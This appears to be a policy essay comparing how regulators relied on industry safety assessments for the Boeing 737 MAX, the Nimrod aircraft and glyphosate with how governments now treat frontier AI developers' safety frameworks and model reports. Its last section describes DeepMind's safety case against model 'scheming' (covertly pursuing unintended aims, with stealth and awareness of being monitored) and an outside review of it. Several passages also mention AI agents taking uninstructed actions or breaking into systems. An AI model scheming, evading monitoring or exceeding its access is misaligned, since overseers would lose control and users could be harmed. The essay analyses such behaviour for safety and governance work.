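If the original version of MCAS moved the stabiliser at the same speed as the new one, it would have reached its limit of 0.6 degrees in 2.2 seconds, and slow and fast pilots would have faced the same movement. The new version needed 9.3 seconds to reach its limit of 2.5 degrees, so the hazard depended on how quickly pilots reacted. A pilot who reacted in four seconds would stop it after about 1.1 degrees, but one who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5. The new version could also activate again five seconds after a pilot corrected it.

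In a November 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic", according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing recorded the test result in successive versions of an internal document from 2015 to 2018 but never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

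### What the FAA saw and what it handed over

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing sent the FAA only a summary of its MCAS hazard assessment, too late for the FAA to influence the design. The details and important assumptions stayed in internal documents like the one that recorded the test pilot's slow reaction. Boeing also failed to update some certification documents after the 2016 change. An FAA engineer who read everything Boeing had submitted would not have learned how far MCAS could move the stabiliser or which sensors it used.

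The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan.

Boeing denies hiding anything. It says it repeatedly mentioned MCAS to regulators, described the system as new, and told them it would now work at low speeds. The committee accepted that the FAA knew about MCAS and had received some information about the change. The disagreement is mostly about who at the FAA knew what. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that the transport department's inspector general found that Boeing submitted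 no documents detailing the greater power of MCAS. According to Courthouse News, FAA flight-test staff knew about the revision, but certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not.

On 30 March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and an FAA official who had not heard about the change agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about the change.

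The FAA meanwhile delegated more of its checking to Boeing, from about 40% of the project's certification plans at the start to 79 of 91 by November 2016. In April 2015 it had decided to keep approval of the stabiliser safety analysis, which covered MCAS. Boeing submitted a revised version in November 2016, and in December the FAA accepted it and gave Boeing the right of approval. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a second safety analysis that dealt with MCAS, because some information needed correcting, and at the same time authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft that March.

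The FAA had marked the two analyses as important enough to judge for itself, but a few months before the deadline it let Boeing make the final judgement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA had followed its established process but did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

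Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157. The first MCAS activation lasted ten seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian flight, about the time MCAS needed to reach its new limit.

### How other countries relied on the FAA

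Few passengers on the two flights lived in the United States, where the aircraft was certified. Aviation authorities rely on one another's assessments in the way WHO recommends for medicines regulators. The authority in the manufacturer's country does the main assessment, and others check selected points before accepting the result. A weakness in the FAA's assessment can therefore affect dozens of countries. At their 2013 meeting, the Boeing employees also agreed to describe MCAS to the European aviation regulator, EASA, as an addition to Speed Trim.

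This reliance continued after the first crash. In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and other authorities adopted the order, which did not mention MCAS. The following month an FAA analysis, made public a year later, estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

After the second crash, foreign regulators grounded the 737 Max without waiting for the FAA. China did so on 11 March 2019 and the EU on 12 March. The FAA was the last major authority to ground it, on 13 March. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes the international review that October as a blow to the FAA's "long-established primacy".

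EASA then insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself, carried out a broader review of the aircraft and flew its own tests. It let the MAX return in January 2021, two months after the FAA, and set some conditions the FAA had not. For example, it allowed pilots to silence the vibrating control column if a faulty sensor had set it off. Airlines in China resumed MAX flights in 2023. The foreign authorities accepted broadly the same redesign as the FAA, but this time some had examined it closely enough to disagree about details.

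### The Nimrod safety case and its independent adviser

The British military had a safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that had flown since 1969, and had paid a second firm to check it. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan a few minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct beside a fuel tank.

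The Ministry of Defence had hired BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, to write the safety case. BAE's engineers were supposed to list the hazards in each part of the aircraft, judge how serious they were and show how the risks were controlled. When BAE presented the work as finished in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave, who called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", found that BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state.

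The ministry's independent adviser was QinetiQ, a defence research company. BAE neither chose nor paid QinetiQ, so it had the formal independence that auditors in Gujarat lacked before the experiment. Even so, QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting at which BAE handed over the work, and supported approval without reading BAE's reports properly. Haddon-Cave described its approach as "lax and compliant". The ministry's project team, which had hired QinetiQ, wanted the safety case finished, and QinetiQ gave it no reason to delay.

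The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and classed the fire risk from the hot-air ducts as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave counted a duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 among the missed warnings. He thought competent work on the safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

Everyone involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case documented a conclusion they had already reached. QinetiQ had no stake in BAE's answer but seems to have made the same assumption.

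### How much of the glyphosate assessment came from the applicants

Glyphosate is the most widely used weedkiller in the world. The EU has to renew its approval of such chemicals periodically, and one national authority drafts the assessment for EFSA. For the renewal that began in 2012, the German risk institute BfR wrote the part on human health. The applicants, a group of manufacturers that included Monsanto, had submitted their own studies and a review of the published research.

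In January 2019 Stefan Weber, an Austrian researcher who specialises in plagiarism, and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, a biochemist at an environmental organisation, published a comparison of the two texts. Members of the European Parliament who opposed glyphosate had commissioned it. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden classed 50.1% of the text in the chapters assessing published research on health risks as plagiarism. BfR had copied whole pages from the application without marking them, including judgements on whether particular studies were reliable. It had also copied the applicants' description of how they selected and evaluated the literature, and presented it as its own method.

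BfR defended the practice, saying that assessors normally reuse passages from an application when they have checked them and agree, and that its staff had evaluated the original studies independently. EFSA supported BfR. The defence is partly reasonable, because a toxicologist gains nothing by rewording a company's accurate description of a rat experiment.

But readers can't tell from copied text, any more than from an agreement rate, whether the assessor checked the passage before agreeing with it. The copied paragraph on method is harder to excuse because it described the applicants' work. BfR could easily have used quotation marks, which would have let readers see which judgements were its own.

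The copying does not show that BfR's conclusion was wrong. When the approval came up for renewal again, France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden drafted the assessment together, and in 2023 EFSA again found no critical concern that would block renewal. This is only moderate reassurance, because the new assessors still depended heavily on the companies' studies.

### What changed afterwards

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose critical safety information and limits the FAA's power to delegate decisions on critical features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the act also allows larger penalties for companies that put undue pressure on delegates. Boeing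 had paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that included such allegations, a trivial sum for a company of its size.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once for each event, and leave the pilot enough control to overcome it. The FAA (2022) described its own review of the single sensor, the repeated commands and the system's power. The agency explains in its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) that it also saw a need for independent specialists to evaluate the redesign.

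Boeing may have had too much influence even over that review. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that the company had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times. The original rating had depended on an assumption about those times. The Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and the FAA agreed to all of them. The inspector general's web page lists two as open, including one on the rule for updating old aircraft models, under which Boeing had certified the MAX.

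The FAA has since returned some powers to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed for three years the company's authority to run a delegated unit. In 2019 it had stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. From 29 September 2025 Boeing could issue some of these certificates again, alternating weeks with the FAA.

That certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design, so the change does not restore the kind of delegation that failed with MCAS. Alternating weeks also lets the FAA check its delegates with little extra effort. If FAA inspectors regularly find more defects in their weeks than Boeing's staff find in theirs, Boeing's staff are probably being too lenient. The comparison would be more reliable if Boeing could not choose which aircraft to present each week.

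Britain went further in separating the regulator from the people it oversees. In 2010 the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority, outside the project teams that buy and manage aircraft. Haddon-Cave had also proposed replacing safety cases with short "risk cases", to make their writers think about what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered the idea and rejected it.

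Since March 2021, the EU has required companies to notify EFSA of the safety studies they commission, and EFSA publishes the studies that support an application. A company that runs four tests and submits only the best one is now breaking the rules. Companies still pay for the studies, and the Commission still decides when national governments deadlock. In 2023, governments again failed to reach a qualified majority on glyphosate, and the Commission renewed its approval for ten years.

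### What a careful reader could have caught

Anyone who read the assessment critically could see some of these failures, but finding the others required access to the product, the company's internal records or its staff.

| Failure | What someone needed in order to notice it |
|---|---|
| BAE left most Nimrod hazards open or unclassified | The safety case |
| BfR copied the applicants' text | The assessment and the application, side by side |
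| Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds | The FAA's own guidance and published research on reaction times |
| Fuel could reach a hot duct on the Nimrod | The aircraft, or engineers who knew it well |
| Boeing made MCAS more powerful | The current design, or the flight-test staff |
| A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond | Boeing's internal records |

An official could have questioned the assumed pilot reaction time without seeing any Boeing documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study supporting the FAA's guidance on it. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected a problem, and the FAA had published research in which private pilots sometimes needed minutes. The team also found that Boeing had met one probability target partly by counting how rarely an aircraft flies in certain conditions,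 a nonstandard practice that a specialist could have spotted in the analysis.

Reading of this kind takes little effort, but the Nimrod case suggests that regulators should not assume it has been done. A reviewer who had counted the open hazards would have found the most serious defect in an afternoon. Comparing BfR's text with the application took longer, but two outsiders managed it.

Even careful reading of an outdated description does not reveal that the product has changed. In its draft review after the first crash, the FAA concluded that an independent reader could not have understood the full MCAS system from Boeing's safety assessment. Similarly, in 2025 a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had declared glyphosate safe, partly because Monsanto employees appeared to have helped write it without acknowledgement. The evidence came from company emails that lawyers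 obtained in lawsuits, and nothing in the article would have alerted a regulator.

Catching a problem also achieves little if the regulator's managers then side with the company. In February 2019 FAA engineers rejected Boeing's plan to remove copper foil that helps protect the 787's fuel tanks from lightning. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. By then Boeing had built about 40 sets of wings without the foil. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FAA managers also overruled at least 18 agency staff on whether debris from an exploding engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable. The managers were legally entitled to do so, but the committee found that they had not answered the objections persuasively.

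On the MAX, the people with the best access were Boeing's own delegates, who already had a duty to the FAA. The inspector general found that Boeing's arrangements did not make them independent enough. Dowling (2021), in *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process*, reports that the same engineer sometimes worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA. Boeing's procedures also required delegates to try to settle their questions inside the company before taking them to the FAA's experts.

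In December 2015 one of these delegates asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. Six months later an adviser to the delegates asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Neither question seems to have reached the FAA.

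## What governments do with safety assessments written by AI developers

Several governments now require safety assessments from developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and developers also write them where no rule requires it. But developers can usually release a model without anyone's permission. Officials rarely have to say whether they accept an assessment, so in most cases nobody outside the company makes a decision that could follow it or go against it. By contrast, Boeing could not deliver a 737 MAX until the FAA had certified the design, even though Boeing's own employees did most of the checking.

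### What developers write

In a safety framework, a company sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them and what protections it will add if it finds them. A typical threshold is the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. When the company releases a model, it publishes a model report, often called a system card, with test results and its reasons for thinking the model safe enough. The company may have to file an incident report if something goes wrong, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer system it wasn't told to access.

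The framework and the model report together resemble a short safety case, but the company both sets the threshold and judges whether the model has crossed it. Boeing also rated its own hazards, but regulators had defined the scale. An AI developer could respond to an unfavorable test result by revising the framework.

### The American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publicly explain any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks they see in using their own models internally.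 Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

No California official has to approve an AI developer's safety documents before release. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about risk, for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty discourages lying but does little about an honest assessment that is too lenient, because a developer that sets a lax threshold and meets it has obeyed the law.

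New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though developers would have made the first judgement about what was unreasonable. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

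Illinois has gone furthest in requiring checks on AI developers. Its law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027, and from 2028 large developers will need an independent audit every year, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Annual audits are poorly suited to deciding whether to release a model, because if a company releases models evenly through the year, the average model will have been in use for six months by the next audit.

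OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has proposed a federal law that would build on the three state laws and replace them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the proposal "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". The proposal requires third-party audits, for example, but an auditor can't do much until someone has settled what counts as passing.

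### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these developers. Most of the leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and, normally by the time of release, a model report, but they don't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

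If the European Commission is dissatisfied with a developer's assessment, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Articles 92 and 93 of the EU AI Act). ComplianceHub, a website on regulatory compliance, says the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026 and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In California, a $1 million penalty would equal 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

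The Act also provides for advisory opinions, as in the regulation of medicines and food. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to act. EFSA gives an opinion on every GM crop that a company wants to sell, but the panel comments only on models it suspects are risky. If the panel sends no alert about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it examined the model and was satisfied or never examined it.

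| Regime | Who receives the developer's assessment | Must an official accept or reject it? | Can an official stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | No | No, though the state can seek penalties afterwards |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | The public and the state, plus an auditor in Illinois from 2028 | No | No, though the states can seek penalties afterwards |
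| European Union | The AI Office | No | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| US federal framework | Agencies that test models by agreement | No such duty in the executive order | The order gives no such power, but officials have delayed one release by request |
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute, by agreement | No | No |

### Government testers who can only advise

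Governments also test models themselves. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, has done this testing. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Google, Microsoft and xAI had just signed voluntary agreements to give it early access, and OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs. The centre has no permanent basis in law.

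President Trump has since ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its page on NIST's website lists unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks among the centre's tasks, but not approving models.

The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work and is much larger. It tests models before and after release if developers let it, but it isn't a regulator and leaves release decisions to the companies.

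Testers without legal power can still get a developer to change its product. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described how the American centre found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. They could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer during a session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report. The British institute sent more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in OpenAI's protections, which led to further fixes. Developers have good reason to fix flaws like these, which are embarrassing and easy to repair, so their willingness to do so is weak evidence that they would postpone a profitable release on the same testers' advice.

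The public sees little of this work. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* described a complete halt in November. That seems too strong, since NIST's list of the centre's publications includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August, and guidance on AI incidents from October.

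The models named in the centre's recent entries, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are Chinese, and their developers had already published the weights, the files needed to run them. An assessment at that stage can warn users but can't affect the release. Tests on unreleased American models might affect a release, but outsiders seldom learn the results.

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. Its first director of 2026, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his past work at Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of NIST took over as acting director.

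### What happened when the US government stepped in

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It asked agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. This formal decision is about whether a model is powerful, not whether it is safe enough to release. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

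Ten days later, Anthropic disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers to comply with a US export control directive. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials believed someone had found a way around the models' protections.

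The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports that the government had suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos 5. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive was less than cooperative when officials asked the company to fix the flaw, but a source close to Anthropic said that its staff had met officials online every day since first hearing of the concern. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Mythos was back on a limited basis by 29 June, after the commerce secretary wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress".

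The directive overrode Anthropic's judgement that the models were fit to release, but it is hard to read as a purely technical decision. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the two were in court. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell how far the directive reflected concern about the models or hostility to the company.

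In the next intervention, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a launch before it happened. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and had planned to release it to everyone, but it agreed to the request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the initial group at about 20 partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

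OpenAI announced the limited preview on 26 June and said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July the administration agreed to a broad launch. The request therefore delayed approval until 12 days after the preview, and public accounts don't make clear whether OpenAI changed the model in that time.

Officials seem to have had no stable standard for restricting model releases. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, the policy writer Dean Ball recalls that in late April Sacks judged GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for making it widely available. Two months later, according to Gold's source, the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos, but officials restricted its release. They may have learned something by then about how attackers use such models. A published standard would have let outsiders judge whether the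 change was justified.

### The framework that only participants can read

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline and went through it with companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The administration had still not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and seems not to have done so since.

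Tests are reasonably kept secret because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help criminals. These reasons don't justify hiding the procedure. The FDA, for example, keeps company data confidential but publishes the rules for consulting a committee. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that outsiders won't learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria officials will apply or which partners get early access.

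*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the June interventions made the framework voluntary "in name only", because every developer now knows what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's statement that it limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request fits this reading, although two interventions in one month don't amount to a settled system. If the argument is right, American officials do accept or reject models, but without written criteria or a published decision, and it is unclear how a company would appeal.

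By the autumn the White House was emphasizing self-regulation. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers:

- controls on each model during training and use;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an external auditor or evaluator;
- a board committee that oversees the results.

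Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties, names no supervising agency and creates no certification. Companies choose their own auditors, as polluting factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The Cato Institute, a think tank, welcomes that freedom in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* because it avoids government licensing of auditors. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might punish companies that break a public promise. The institute also sees a gap in the accord, which does not settle when or on what grounds the government may intervene.

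Government guidance on incidents also leaves the main decision with the developer. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published on 16 October. Under these practices, a company should assess the risks before training or testing an agent, and go ahead only when its own leadership is satisfied. The guidance defines a control incident as significant "uninstructed" action by an AI agent. Misbehaviour doesn't count if an outside attacker tricked the agent into it, although the damage could be the same. Two companies with equally unsafe agents could therefore report different numbers of incidents.

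### Why nobody can compute an agreement rate

To calculate an agreement rate, a researcher needs a list of assessments and an official decision on each that could have gone either way. Both exist for the FDA and its advisory committees. For frontier AI, the number of assessments is growing, but governments have made almost no such decisions on them.

Counting a regulator's silence as acceptance would produce a misleading agreement rate. Suppose developers publish 30 model reports in a year, and officials read ten and object to two. If silence counts as acceptance, the agreement rate is 28 out of 30, or 93%. Among the reports that officials read, it is 80%. By the first method, a regulator that read none of the reports would have an agreement rate of 100%.

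The assessments also all point the same way. FDA committees vote against roughly three new drugs in ten, so it is informative when the agency matches them. A developer that concludes its model is too dangerous normally holds it back, so nearly every model report published with a release supports the release. Cohen's kappa, the measure that corrects the FDA's agreement rate for chance, then becomes useless. If developers always favour release and officials let 93% of models through, the observed agreement is 93%, and so is the agreement expected by chance:

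κ = (0.93 − 0.93) / (1 − 0.93) = 0

Changing the 93% to any other share below 100% still gives zero.

Comparing the two interventions of June 2026 with the centre's 40-odd evaluations does not show that the government accepts 95% of models. The request to OpenAI came from the White House, and the directive to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department after release. The evaluations included models that no American official could have held back. Officials may also have ignored a warning from an evaluation, in which case they would have been overriding the government's own advisers, not the developer.

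California's officials can't defer to developers in the strict sense, because the law gives them no decision to make about release. Unlike the FAA, which delegated a power it held, California never took the equivalent power over AI, so the company decides unless another government intervenes. The Commission is in between. It may act on any model report but doesn't have to respond to one, so doing nothing is a choice that no official has to sign.

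Without new powers, the AI Office could record when its staff received each model's safety report, whether they read it before the model's release and whether they asked for changes. It could publish the totals without disclosing trade secrets, so that researchers would know how often officials read the reports before release and how often they asked for changes.

### The case for "trust but verify"

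Supporters of the California approach think it is too early to ask officials for a verdict. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, argues that policymakers face an evidence dilemma, because acting early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Developers hold most of the technical knowledge, so California lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. Over time, disclosure and incident reports should show what stricter rules ought to contain.

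Several contributors now work for organisations with a stake in the result. One writer is at Anthropic, another is at the California office that receives the reports, and an adviser is at OpenAI. Their argument is still persuasive. British regulators of oil platforms could write sensible goals for safety cases because engineers already knew how platforms failed. Nobody has comparable experience with AI agents that act on their own, and an official who had to approve a model today would probably use tests that the developers invented.

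California's system is weak at checking what developers report. A developer's framework and its summary of internal risks show the state what the company believes. The Office of Emergency Services can find broken promises by comparing documents, much as two outsiders compared the German glyphosate assessment with the application, but it can't find a fault that appears only when someone tests the model. The Carnegie report accepts that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and more complete information on serious incidents. Until the state has both, officials will depend mostly on the developers' good faith.

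### The case for mandatory approval

Supporters of compulsory review compare AI with other dangerous industries. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, points out that drug companies can't approve their own drugs and says that Boeing can't certify its own planes. The Boeing comparison is weaker than it sounds because the FAA delegates much of its certification authority to the company, but the FAA can take that authority back.

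MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill that Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer and Republican congressman Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would give the NSA access to a covered model and to information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to adopt its recommendations before release. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace this review.

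The bill's default matters as much as the review because, as with Europe's GM crops, it settles many cases in advance. If the NSA misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. If developers submitted 20 models in a year and the agency could review only 12, they could release the other eight unreviewed. With the opposite default, those eight would wait, and companies would press Congress to hire more reviewers or weaken the rule.

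Sixty days is also short. The EMA's committee has 210 days to assess a new medicine, and the trials it judges follow long-established methods. An overloaded NSA might approve whatever the developer's own tests supported, and its approval would give those tests undeserved authority.

Opponents worry more about abuse than about delay. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other, or hold back a competitor's product to help a company in which his family has invested. It still wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. AEI, a conservative think tank, prefers that the government have permanent access to models before release but no control over the release itself. Officials would learn about dangerous abilities early,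 but a developer could ignore their advice.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Anthropic was able to switch off two models within hours of receiving the directive because customers used them through its own computers. A government that can order such a model withdrawn may tolerate a lenient assessment for a while, provided it learns of the problem quickly and the first misuse isn't catastrophic. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, even if the Commission orders it to under Article 93. The argument for a government decision before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models, but an American approval rule would not apply to the Chinese companies that publish many of the best ones.

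## What outside reviewers change in AI developers' safety assessments

Officials rarely have to judge a developer's safety assessment, so researchers outside government often review it most closely. Some work from what the developer has published. Others work inside the company on terms it has agreed to, which gives them much more evidence but leaves them dependent on its goodwill.

### A safety case reviewed from outside

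In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that causing such harm would require both the stealth of a top human operator and situational awareness, which is roughly a model's understanding of its own circumstances, such as whether people are monitoring it. DeepMind tested the model on tasks that stood in for these abilities and concluded that the model lacked at least one of them.

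This argument doesn't require proving that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder. But it depends on the claim that a scheming model would need both abilities. If a model could do severe harm without much stealth, its poor results on the stealth tests would not be reassuring.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review by six people who each worked about one day a week for three months. DeepMind did not hire them, but it clarified what its main claim meant before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers thought the safety case was unusually explicit compared with what other developers publish, and noted that they could review it only because DeepMind had made it public.

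The reviewers could not establish what DeepMind was claiming. The company had not defined "severe harm", and in another paper had called its definition a question for society. The reviewers therefore had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "the model" included its tools, memory and safety filters, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The extent of deployment matters because a model that helps to maintain Search and Android could do far more damage than one that only helps researchers with experiments.

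DeepMind's argument that an AI would need stealth to cause severe harm relied on the premise that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind described its support for this premise as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph. In it, DeepMind observed that companies' ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging them, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers called this an intuitive analogy.

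The reviewers responded to DeepMind with two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The second example is weaker because the loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold. DeepMind could also reply that companies watch for sabotage more carefully than for bugs. But in both cases ordinary checks missed a harmful change that nobody was trying to hide, and a model with the right permissions might need only one such change.

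The reviewers also wanted to know when the safety case would stop being valid. DeepMind is working to make its models more capable, and some of the abilities that make a model useful would also undermine the safety case. The reviewers recommended that developers state in advance what behaviour would invalidate a safety case.

The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise. If DeepMind's managers never used it, its faults did not affect the release, but it also doesn't explain why they thought the release was safe. The review came out in April 2026, long after the release, so it could not have changed that decision.

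This review took about four person-months, so ten people working full time could review 30 safety cases a year in similar depth. Those reviews would share this one's main limitation, which is that the reviewers had no access to any hazard analysis that DeepMind might have done internally. The reviewers did find gaps in the reasoning and definitions, much as an attentive reader could have found the open hazards in the Nimrod safety case.

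### Whether the person deciding understands the case

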